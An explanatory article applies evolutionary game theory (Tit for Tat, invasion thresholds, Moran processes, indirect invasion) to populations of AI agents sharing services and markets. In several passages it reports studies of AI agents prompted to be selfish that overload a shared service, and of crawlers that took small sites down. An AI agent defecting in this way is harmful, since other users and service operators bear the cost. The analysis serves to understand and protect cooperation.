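# Can cooperation among AI agents survive weaker or exploitative newcomers?

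## What does it mean for an agent to invade a cooperative population?

AI agents are programs that act for a person or a company with little supervision. Most now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As their numbers grow, agents from different developers end up sharing markets, services and computing resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which many assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service with limited capacity. An assistant can send as many requests as suit its user, or it can hold back to keep the service fast. Each user gains from an assistant that doesn't hold back, but if most assistants behave that way, the service slows down for everyone.

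This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting (here, by consuming aggressively) whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. The assistants in this example are anonymous to each other and have no channel for agreeing on limits. Their users can't step in because the decisions come too fast to approve one by one. Willis and colleagues point to a similar case that has already happened, in which the crawlers that AI companies use to collect training data sent so much traffic to some small code-hosting websites that the sites went down.

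Suppose most of the assistants do hold back, and a few arrive that don't. In evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s to explain conflicts between animals, the type that makes up nearly all of a population is the resident, and a different type that enters in small numbers is the invader. The rare type invades when it spreads because it earns more than the residents do. A newcomer that cheats a few residents and then disappears has not invaded, and neither has one that does badly and stays rare.

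### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model of a social dilemma between two agents is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. These are the usual payoffs to the agent making the choice:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting is better either way, so two agents who reason like this get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

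Repeating the game lets an agent base its next move on its partner's last one. The continuation probability is the chance after each round that the same two agents will play another. If it is 0.9, they play ten rounds on average. The ending is random because if both agents knew which round was the last, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it. The best-known rule for this game is Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. It is a reciprocator, meaning an agent that cooperates with cooperators and withholds cooperation from defectors.

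A population of agents that always cooperate and a population of agents that play Tit for Tat behave identically until a defector arrives. In both, everyone cooperates in every round, and over ten rounds each agent earns 30 from each partner. A constant defector earns 5 per round against an unconditional cooperator, or 50 in all. Against Tit for Tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining nine, for a total of 14, which is less than half of what cooperating earns. The Tit for Tat population has a cooperative norm in a fuller sense than the first population's habit of cooperating, because its rule also covers how to treat those who break it.

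### When is a resident safe?

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so rarely use them to the full against their own species. Snakes, for example, wrestle without biting. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. They thought this was too weak, since an individual that broke the convention might still benefit, so they looked for behaviour that selection acting on individuals would preserve. They called a behaviour an evolutionarily stable strategy if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it.

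Their exact definition has two conditions. Write E(X, Y) for the payoff to X when it plays against Y. A resident R is evolutionarily stable if, for every possible invader I, one of these holds:

1. E(R, R) > E(I, R), or
2. E(R, R) = E(I, R) and E(R, I) > E(I, I).

While the invader is rare, nearly every agent's partner is a resident, so the first condition for resisting invasion is that residents do better against residents than invaders do. If the two types tie, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with invaders, and residents must do better in those meetings than invaders do against each other. Maynard Smith and Price added this second condition because an invader that only ties can still become more common by luck, known as drift, until invaders meet each other often enough to affect the outcome.

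In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of defectors resists invasion by a lone cooperator, who gets 0 while the defectors get 1 against each other. A population of cooperators can be invaded, because a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperators get 3 against each other. Over ten rounds, Tit for Tat players score 30 against each other and a lone constant defector scores only 14 against them, so it can't invade. But a lone Tit for Tat player can't invade a population of constant defectors either, because it loses the first round and ends with 9, while the defectors score 10 against each other. Each strategy is therefore stable against the other, and which one spreads depends on whether defectors start above about 94% of the population, given these payoffs.

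### How fast does an invader spread?

The two conditions only cover an invader that is vanishingly rare. To follow what happens afterwards, researchers use the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker (1978) set out in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. If x is the share of a type in the population, f its payoff and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

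A type's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Taylor and Jonker's version in discrete steps is easier to work by hand. It treats an agent's payoff as the number of copies the agent adds to the population in one step, while the agent stays on. If a type has share x and payoff f, and the average payoff is f̄, its new share is x(f + 1)/(f̄ + 1).

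If 90% of agents in the ten-round game always cooperate, 10% always defect, and pairs form at random, a cooperator earns 30 against another cooperator and nothing against a defector, averaging 0.9 × 30 = 27. A defector averages 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46. The population average is 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 46 = 28.9. With 1 added to each payoff, the defectors' share after one step is 0.1 × 47/29.9, or 15.7%. Defectors earn more than cooperators in any mixture, so their share keeps growing until no cooperators remain.

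Suppose the residents play Tit for Tat instead of cooperating unconditionally, and everything else stays the same. A resident now earns 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 9 = 27.9, a defector earns 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 13.6, and the population average is 26.47. The defectors' share falls from 10% to 5.1% in one step. Only the residents' response to the defectors has changed.

### Small populations and luck

The replicator equation describes populations so large that luck averages out, so it is a poor fit for a dozen agents sharing a service. The usual tool for small groups is the Moran process. At each step, the process copies one agent, favouring those with high payoffs, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random, so the population size stays fixed. If no new types enter, one type eventually takes over completely, which is called fixation.

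A bad strategy can take over a population by luck, and a good one can die out the same way, so researchers need to know how likely a takeover is by chance alone. If no type has an advantage, each of the N agents is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole final population, so a single newcomer takes over with probability 1/N. More generally, a type with no advantage takes over with probability equal to its starting share. In a population of twelve, that is about 8% for one agent and about 33% for four.

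Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, used this baseline to redefine stability. In a population of size N, they count a resident as stable only if a single invader earns less than the residents and has a chance of fixation below 1/N. The second requirement is needed because an invader that is at a disadvantage while rare may do well enough once it is more common that its chance of taking over exceeds 1/N. They showed that this can be true of a lone Tit for Tat player among constant defectors when the population is neither very small nor very large. They conclude that in small populations, passing the 1973 test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a resident to be safe.

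Without this baseline, results can also be misread. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran a Moran process on strategies that current language models had written, in populations of twelve agents with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In some runs, eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, and every move had a 10% chance of flipping into its opposite. With strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the plainest prompt, the aggressive type took over in 60% of 500 runs. A type that starts with eight of the twelve agents would take over 67% of the time by chance alone, so selection, if anything, slightly disfavored aggression.

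### What counts as reproduction for an AI agent?

These models don't require agents to reproduce. Taylor and Jonker already allowed a strategy to spread either because parents pass it on to their offspring or because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. Switching is the natural interpretation for AI agents, and it can happen in at least three ways.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who can copy each other. Each user has a model and an attitude, which is the general disposition (selfish or collective) that a prompt gives the model. Users meet in pairs, and each learns which model and attitude the other uses and roughly how well that set-up performs, but not the detailed strategy, which most users never see. A user then copies the other's set-up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much higher the other's payoff is and β sets how strongly payoffs matter.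 Payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and β is set to 1, so selection is weak. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and the largest possible gap raises this only to 73%. Selfish set-ups still took over in large groups. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which would presumably slow real users down.

Companies can also switch models, and developers can build on the ones that sell. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares ordinary industry practice to evolution. Fine-tuning a new model from an existing one corresponds to inheritance, and changes in the data or training objective correspond to variation. Selection occurs through benchmark scores, because high-scoring models attract more use and so leave more descendants. The analogy is plausible and motivates a simulation, but it doesn't show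 how strongly these processes operate in practice.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that selection can change how a population of agents behaves even when the agents know nothing about it. The study gave twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. Each agent that went bankrupt was replaced by one with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second.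 The agents never learned the payment rule or got feedback on their answers.

The second market rewarded only short answers, and accuracy collapsed because short answers tended to be worse. Cooperation could also disappear as a side effect of selection for something else, such as low cost. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but the rewording itself may have pushed prompts towards accuracy, which would account for part of the gain in the first market. The agents also never interacted with one another, so the experiment demonstrates selection but not exploitation.

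The standard equations are a poorer fit for agents that developers retrain on past outcomes. The replicator dynamics and the basic Moran process only change how common existing types are. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this Darwinian evolution and compare it mathematically with Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals learn and pass on what they learned. In their model, Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, because selection has to build it up from a few carriers. Lamarckian adaptation avoids this delay because existing individuals move towards the better behaviour by learning. Agents that generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still, provided that learning is effective enough. If this carries over to social dilemmas, which the paper does not model, members of a cooperative population could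 learn to defect through retraining, without an outsider introducing defection.

### Three kinds of newcomer

The obvious threat is an exploitative agent, which defects because defecting benefits it. The simplest example is an agent that always defects. Exploitative agents spread if residents let them keep their gains. They don't have to be malicious. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, prompting for a "self-interested" or "opportunistic" strategy was enough to produce agents that cooperated far less, and an ordinary user who asks for the best possible deal might get something similar.

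An agent can also do harm through lack of skill, by sending the wrong move when it means to cooperate or by misreading what its partner did. Game theorists usually model this as noise, errors that turn an intended action into its opposite. The partner can't tell such an error from a deliberate defection. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0. Each averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it earned before. An error-prone agent may well earn less than the residents and never spread, so it can damage cooperation without invading. Retaliation is also less likely to deter an unskilled agent. Willis and colleagues had their models write a complete strategy in advance partly because language models that choose move by move can fail to recognise even an opponent that is mirroring them. An agent that misses this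 won't learn from retaliation, although its user may notice the poor results and replace it.

The least obvious danger is a newcomer that cooperates with everybody and punishes nobody. In a population of reciprocators, it earns exactly what they earn. Maynard Smith and Price found an early example in their computer simulation of fighting strategies. The strategies included Retaliator, which fights by the rules but answers a dangerous attack in kind, and Mouse, which never attacks and flees if attacked. Both average 29.0 per contest against Retaliator, and both also average 29.0 against Mouse. Retaliator therefore ties on both parts of the stability test, so Mouse can become more common through random drift.

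This matters because Mouse, though harmless itself, makes probing profitable for a third strategy, Prober-Retaliator, which occasionally tries a dangerous attack and presses on if the opponent doesn't hit back. Prober-Retaliator averages only 26.9 against Retaliators and stays rare among them, but it averages 56.7 against Mouse. Because it gains much more from each Mouse than it loses to each Retaliator, it comes out ahead once Mouse exceeds about 7% of the population, and it then replaces Retaliator as the main type.

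Maynard Smith and Price noted that a real population would always contain some animals that behave like Mouse because they are young, old, ill or injured, regardless of selection. AI populations probably have an equivalent. A developer that trains a model to be agreeable to everyone will keep adding unconditional cooperators to the population, largely regardless of how well they do there.

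## How many defectors does it take to overturn cooperation between pairs?

In the ten-round game, constant defectors overturn a population of Tit for Tat players only if they make up more than about 94% of it at the start. This threshold is high mostly because partners are assumed to meet ten times on average. It falls when they meet less often, and below a certain average number of meetings, one defector is enough.

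### How often partners must meet

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, worked out how likely another round has to be for Tit for Tat to hold its ground. Axelrod, a political scientist, had developed the biological side of the theory with the biologist William Hamilton. If w is the continuation probability, the first round always takes place, the second takes place with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on. The expected number of rounds is

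n = 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w).

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent can expect these totals:

| | Partner plays Tit for Tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat earns | 3n | n − 1 |
| A constant defector earns | n + 4 | n |

These formulas generalise the ten-round totals. For example, the defector's total of n + 4 is 5 points for the first round plus 1 for each of the n − 1 later rounds.

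While defectors are rare, nearly everyone's partner plays Tit for Tat, so only the left-hand column matters. Tit for Tat earns more than defecting if 3n > n + 4, which means that pairs play more than two rounds on average, or that w is above 0.5. In general, the critical value of w is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Here it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A defector gains 2 points once, by getting 5 instead of 3, and then loses 2 points in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore earns more if the partners can expect less than one further round.

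At exactly 0.5, the two types tie. Axelrod's test treats a tie as safe because it requires only that no newcomer do better than the residents. Tit for Tat fails Maynard Smith and Price's second condition, however, because defectors earn 2 against each other while Tit for Tat players earn only 1 against defectors. Axelrod gives a higher threshold, 2/3, for resisting every possible rule, because an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to deter than one that always defects.

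Axelrod gives an example of what happens when w falls. When a manufacturer is about to go bankrupt, even its best customers start refusing to pay, and complain of defects or late delivery. They do this because they no longer expect to need this supplier. Axelrod also uses w for how much a later payoff is worth compared with one now. An agent that a company judges only on this week's sales has a low w in this sense, even if it will deal with the same partners for years.

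Cooperation can continue when the individual partners change. In the trenches of the First World War, opposing units that faced each other for long periods often avoided doing much harm between battles, and answered a breach with two or three shots for one. Battalions rotated out of the line about every eight days, but these arrangements survived because the outgoing battalion explained them to the incoming one. An AI agent that replaces an older version could presumably keep up a partnership in the same way, if it inherits the record of past dealings. An agent that starts every session with an empty memory can't play Tit for Tat across sessions, even with the same partner.

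### The invasion threshold

Once defectors are no longer rare, the right-hand column of the table matters too. Let x be the share of Tit for Tat players, and suppose that agents meet at random. A Tit for Tat player then averages 3nx + (n − 1)(1 − x), and a defector averages (n + 4)x + n(1 − x). The difference between them is

(2n − 4)x − (1 − x),

which is positive when x > 1/(2n − 3). This is the invasion threshold for Tit for Tat, the share it must exceed before selection favours it.

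At w = 0.9, a Tit for Tat player earns 30 points with a Tit for Tat partner, while a defector would earn 14. With a defecting partner, Tit for Tat earns 9 points and a defector would earn 10. Tit for Tat therefore gains 16 points in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so it earns more on average than defection when it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. At w = 0.6, Tit for Tat earns 7.5 points to a defector's 6.5 with a Tit for Tat partner, and 1.5 to 2.5 with a defecting one. The gain and the loss are now both 1 point, so Tit for Tat must make up more than half the population.

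| Continuation probability | Average rounds | Tit for Tat spreads above | Defectors spread above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | no share | any share |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Most of the change happens between two and four rounds. Ten rounds give reciprocators nearly all the protection they need, so extending to a hundred adds little.

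Cooperation can start to decline without any agent changing strategy if w, the probability that a pair plays another round, falls. Suppose 40% of agents play Tit for Tat and 60% always defect. At w = 0.9, the Tit for Tat agents average 17.4 points and the defectors 11.6, so cooperation spreads even though defectors are the majority. At w = 0.6, the Tit for Tat agents average 3.9 and the defectors 4.1, so cooperation declines. A platform could cause this decline by accident if it started matching its agents with strangers more often.

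The threshold is unstable, so a population slightly above or below it moves further away. As defectors spread, each remaining reciprocator meets fewer other reciprocators and falls further behind the defectors. Lengthening the partnerships again can reverse this, but only if enough reciprocators are left. With w back at 0.9, a population that has fallen to 20% Tit for Tat would recover, but one at 3% would not.

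All of this assumes that an agent treats each partner according to that partner's own record. Otherwise, a single defector can do far more damage than these thresholds suggest. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels* simulates agents whose experience with one partner sometimes affects how they treat another. One constant defector among Tit for Tat players could eventually turn all of them into defectors, whatever the population structure and however rarely this crosstalk occurred. This could happen even if the defector earned no more than anyone else. Cooperation didn't collapse when the residents forgave a third of defections at random, but it still settled below its full level. An AI agent that pools its memories of how other agents behave might be vulnerable in this way. In groups larger than two, an agent often can't respond to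 each partner separately at all, because it can't withhold a shared benefit from just one member.

### No safe share for unconditional cooperators

Defectors outearn unconditional cooperators whether partnerships last ten rounds or any other number. If the cooperators have share x and everyone else defects, the defectors' lead is

[5nx + n(1 − x)] − 3nx = n(1 + x).

The defectors' lead is positive for every x, so there is no threshold. Over ten rounds, it is close to 10 points when cooperators are rare and close to 20 when almost all agents are cooperators. The lead grows in proportion to n, so longer partnerships make things worse. Repeated meetings protect Tit for Tat, but here they only give a defector more chances to exploit an agent that never retaliates.

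Reciprocators can protect some unconditional cooperators from invasion by defectors. If a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest plays Tit for Tat, with w = 0.9, everyone earns 30. A lone defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each reciprocator, for an average of 14 + 36y. It does worse than the residents when y is below 4/9, or about 44%, and spreads when y is above that.

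Such an exploiter may still not last, because it eliminates the agents it depends on. Axelrod ran a computer tournament of 62 entries and then simulated what would happen if successful entries became more common from one generation to the next. An exploitative program called Harrington spread for about two hundred generations, but the weak programs it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth generation Harrington had died out too. Tit for Tat was the most common program by then. The exploiter's decline may not save the unconditional cooperators in a mixed population, since they are the agents it eliminates.

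### Twelve agents instead of a million

In a small population, an unfavoured type can cross the threshold by luck. The Moran process, which here picks agents for copying in proportion to their payoffs, can be used to calculate how often this happens. The table below gives the chance that constant defectors take over a population of twelve whose other members play Tit for Tat.

| Defectors at the start | By luck alone | With w = 0.9 | With w = 0.6 |
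|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| 6 | 50% | 13% | 66% |
| 11 | 92% | 84% | 98% |

At w = 0.9, even six defectors in twelve usually fail to overturn cooperation. The bottom row shows the reverse invasion, a single Tit for Tat player among eleven defectors. Tit for Tat takes over about 16% of the time, nearly twice as often as it would by chance alone, although it could never spread in an infinite population. It starts at a disadvantage, but if other players happen to copy it once or twice, that is enough to bring it past the threshold.

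At w = 0.6 a lone defector does better than luck. This is surprising at first, because the threshold for defectors is 50% and one agent in twelve is far below it. The threshold comes from the infinite model, though, and small populations are harder on reciprocators. When a Tit for Tat player gives a defector 5 points in the first round, those points go to one of only eleven rivals. Nowak and colleagues derived a condition for any population size N, on the assumption that payoffs have only a slight effect on who gets copied. A newcomer whose payoffs are a against its own type and b against residents, while residents earn c against it and d against each other, takes over more often than luck would allow if

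a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

With the totals for w = 0.6, a lone defector meets this condition in any population smaller than 17. The same condition implies that selection favours a lone Tit for Tat player among defectors only when partnerships last, on average, more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four, and more than 3 in a very large population.

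### The one-third rule

For large N the condition reduces to a + 2b > c + 2d. When each type does best against its own kind, this holds exactly when the newcomer's invasion threshold is below one third, a result known as the one-third rule. The rule lets us answer a question about luck in finite populations by looking at the threshold, which is much easier to calculate.

At w = 0.9, the threshold for Tit for Tat is 1/17, well below a third, so selection favours a lone Tit for Tat player taking over a population of defectors. A lone defector in a Tit for Tat population has a threshold of 16/17, so selection works against it. At w = 0.6, both thresholds are one half, and neither type takes over more often than chance would predict. When w is between 0.5 and 5/9, selection favours a lone defector's takeover even though Tit for Tat passes the 1973 stability test.

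*Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) applied the rule in both directions to a simpler game, in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. In this game, reciprocators need a much larger benefit to spread among defectors than to resist them. If w is 0.5, reciprocators pass the infinite-population test against rare defectors once b is more than twice c. A lone defector is less likely to take over than it would be by luck alone only if b is more than 2.5 times c. A lone reciprocator among defectors is more likely to take over than it would be by luck alone only if b is more than 4 times c.

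*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) traced the figure of one third to the partners that agents meet during an attempted takeover. A newcomer type starts with one member, and most attempts end early, so the population spends more of the attempt with few newcomers than with many. If payoffs barely matter, the number of steps at which the population changes from a state with j newcomers is proportional to N − j. Averaged over the attempt, one third of an agent's partners are newcomers and two thirds are residents. The newcomer type is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone if it earns more than the residents against that mixture. When Tit for Tat players enter a population of defectors at w = 0.9, they earn 16 on average against this mixture, while the defectors earn 11.3.

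The rule needs a large population and weak selection, and the larger the population, the weaker selection must be. *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* (Sample and Allen, 2016) proves that the rule holds only if selection becomes weak before the population becomes large. Roughly, the strength of selection multiplied by the population size must be much less than 1. If the population becomes large first, a newcomer that starts at any disadvantage, as a Tit for Tat player among defectors always does, has almost no chance of taking over.

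With w = 0.9 and full-strength payoffs, a lone Tit for Tat player takes over a population of 100 defectors about 4% of the time, compared with 1% by luck. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about 0.07%, below the 0.1% expected by luck. The threshold is 6% of the population in both cases, which is about six agents in the smaller population and nearly sixty in the larger. The advantage in the smaller population is also fragile. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, where occasional errors make Tit for Tat players retaliate against each other, the chance in a population of 100 was only 1.3%.

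These failures mostly favour cooperative residents. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that stronger selection only makes takeover harder for a newcomer that starts at a disadvantage in a large population. If a defector's threshold is above one third, selection doesn't favour its takeover at any strength they considered. Small populations are the exception, as in the example of twelve agents at w = 0.6. AI agents will usually live in populations that grow and shrink, and *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold for these.

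### Meeting one's own kind

So far we have assumed that agents meet at random. If reciprocators meet each other more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment, they need a smaller share of the population. In a simple model, a fraction r of each agent's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper on combining kinship with reciprocity, uses this model and points out that the agents need not be related, as long as they meet non-randomly with respect to strategy.

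Take w = 0.6, where Tit for Tat needs half the population under random meeting, and let r be 0.1. If 2/9 of agents play Tit for Tat, a reciprocator now meets another reciprocator in 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 30% of its meetings. A defector meets one in only 0.9 × 2/9 = 20%. The reciprocator averages 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 3.3. The defector averages 0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.3. So one meeting in ten with its own kind lowers the threshold for Tit for Tat from 50% to about 22%. In general the threshold is

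[1 − 2nr/(1 − r)]/(2n − 3),

and at w = 0.6 it reaches zero when r is 1/6. Beyond that, reciprocators spread from any share, however small.

Axelrod made the same point with clusters, small groups of newcomers that sometimes deal with each other but make up a negligible share of everyone else's dealings. At w = 0.9, Tit for Tat players can invade a population of defectors if 5% of their meetings are with each other. At w = 0.5, they need more than a fifth. Axelrod imagined business school classmates who join different firms, start by cooperating and then reciprocate. They could profit in an otherwise uncooperative industry if one deal in twenty was with a classmate's firm.

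Clustering doesn't help defectors in the same way. A rare defector earns 14 from a Tit for Tat player and only 10 from another defector, so defectors earn less the more they interact with each other. Axelrod proved that any rule that is never the first to defect can resist a cluster of newcomers if it can resist a single one, provided the newcomers remain a trivial part of the residents' environment.

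Assortment can even protect agents that cooperate unconditionally, but they need much more of it. In a population of unconditional cooperators, a rare defector meets its own kind with probability r and earns 1 per round when it does and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4r. That falls below the cooperators' 3 only if r is above one half. Repetition and assortment work better together. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) allowed any strategy that a simple machine with finite memory could carry out. With repetition alone, populations swung endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was more common, because harmless variants kept leaving populations vulnerable to exploiters. Adding a small amount of assortment was enough for high levels of cooperation.

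For AI agents, assortment might arise because one company's agents mostly deal with each other, or because a platform sends repeat business to agents with good records. Sorting agents by developer would help only to the extent that agents from the same developer share a strategy. If users can prompt the same model to be either cooperative or selfish, an agent's developer is a poor predictor of its behavior.

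A fixed network of neighbours is a common source of assortment, since copies of a strategy tend to end up next to each other. Whether it helps cooperation depends on how strategies spread. Ohtsuki and Nowak compared several rules for agents that play and compete only with their neighbours. Under one rule, an agent compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and may switch strategy, much as the users do in Willis and colleagues' simulation. With few neighbours, reciprocators then find it harder to resist defectors than in a well-mixed population, although a lone reciprocator among defectors finds it easier to take over. Under another rule, an agent drops out at random and its neighbours compete to fill the gap. This makes it easier for reciprocators both to resist defectors and to take over from them, because the agents competing for the gap are often not direct neighbours, so a defector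 may not have gained its payoff by exploiting the reciprocator it competes with.

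## Is any cooperative rule safe against every possible invader?

No strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable, meaning able to hold off every rare alternative, if partners are likely enough to meet again. Tit for Tat, for example, can hold off constant defectors but not every other invader. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed this for pure strategies, which never randomise. They thought the result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity.

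### The untested parts of a rule

Agents that always cooperate with each other never use the part of their rule that responds to defection. In a population of Tit for Tat players, for example, nobody defects, so nobody retaliates. A newcomer that differs only in how it responds to defection therefore behaves just like the residents and earns just as much. If a third type arrives, which of the two does better depends on how each treats it.

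Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives an example in which Tit for Two Tats enters a population of Tit for Tat players. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. A few agents of a third type, Suspicious Tit for Tat, also keep turning up; they defect in the first round and then copy their partner. With the usual payoffs and w = 0.9, Tit for Tat collects 23.7 points on average against a suspicious partner, because each copies the other's last move and they take turns defecting. Tit for Two Tats collects 27, because it doesn't retaliate against the first defection, its partner copies its cooperation, and both cooperate from the second round on. The two rules score the same in all other pairings, so Tit for Two Tats gains on Tit for Tat without relying on chance.

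The suspicious agents benefit too. They earn 32 from Tit for Two Tats players, who earn only 30 from each other, and they spread until they make up about 11% of the population. Most agents still cooperate at that point, but Tit for Tat is no longer the resident strategy.

Something similar can happen to any rule. Whatever the residents would do after an unusual move, some possible third type would reward a different response. If the future matters enough, that reward outweighs any immediate loss from responding differently. Under the condition Brembs gives, a continuation probability above 1/3 is enough with the usual payoffs. Lorberbaum extended the proof to randomising strategies in 1994. These results make it hard to predict which strategies will stay common, as *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* points out.

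Axelrod's claim that Tit for Tat is stable holds under his own definition, which counts a tie with a newcomer as safe. Boyd and Lorberbaum required that, if there is a tie, the residents also do at least as well as the newcomer against every third strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* compares the rival definitions.

The impossibility proof also assumes that agents never make mistakes. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of a mistake. Mistakes bring every part of a rule into use, which can break ties between rules that otherwise behave identically. To be stable, the strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, and Tit for Tat isn't. If a Tit for Tat partner defects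 once by mistake, retaliating makes the two agents take turns defecting, which is worth 26.3 points at w = 0.9, while continuing to cooperate is worth 30. Constant defection meets the requirement, so a stable rule need not be cooperative.

### How harmless newcomers let defectors in

Unconditional cooperators are more dangerous to a Tit for Tat population than Tit for Two Tats is. Like Mouse among the Retaliators, they score the same as the residents, so their share drifts by chance. In a Moran process, a strategy that starts with one agent and has no advantage or disadvantage has a 1/k chance of reaching k agents before dying out.

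At w = 0.9, as calculated earlier, a defector starts to outearn the residents once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population (about 44%). If partnerships last n rounds on average, the critical share is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is always below one half. In a population of 100, unconditional cooperators have about one chance in 45 of growing from a single agent to the 4/9 threshold. The chance is smaller in a larger population, but more newcomers also appear, so size alone gives little protection.

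A defector that profits at first doesn't necessarily take over. Like Harrington in Axelrod's simulation, it may die out once it has reduced the number of agents it can exploit. Under the replicator equation, if a few defectors enter when 60% of the population cooperates unconditionally, they spread to about 21% and then die out. The remaining population is about 26% unconditional cooperators and 74% Tit for Tat players, and it is safe from defectors until drift raises the share of unconditional cooperators again. If the defectors enter when that share is 90%, there are too few Tit for Tat players to stop them, and everyone ends up defecting.

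The dividing line is (n − 2)/(n − 1), exactly twice the share at which defectors start to profit:

| Continuation probability | Unconditional cooperators needed for defectors to profit | Unconditional cooperators needed for defectors to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 99% |

Long partnerships therefore do little to stop defectors from getting in, but they make the population much more likely to recover. This calculation assumes that no more unconditional cooperators arrive. If a developer keeps releasing them, the defectors will continue to have agents to exploit.

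### Why populations cycle

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can resist every indirect invasion if the probability of another round is high enough. In an indirect invasion, a newcomer that does exactly as well as the residents spreads by drift, which allows another strategy to invade that couldn't have done so alone.

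Defectors are vulnerable in the same way. Suspicious Tit for Tat ties with constant defection, because neither ever cooperates first, so it can drift into a population of defectors. That can let in a newcomer that cooperates for two rounds before copying its partner. At w = 0.9, the newcomer earns only 8.1 from a constant defector, less than the 10 that defectors earn from each other. But it earns 27 from a suspicious agent, because both cooperate from the second round on. It outearns the residents once suspicious agents exceed about 10% of the population, which takes much less drift than the 44% that defectors need to invade a Tit for Tat population. How often such invasions happen also depends on how often the right newcomers appear.

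García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, looked for these invasions in simulations. Each agent was a program with a list of internal states, and each state set the agent's next move and which state would follow each possible move by its opponent. Random changes could add or delete states, alter a move or redirect a transition, and programs could grow to any size. When each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, populations of 512 and 1,024 agents kept swinging between cooperation and defection. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. In populations of more than 500, over 80% of the departures from an equilibrium were indirect invasions, and in populations of 1,000, all of them were.

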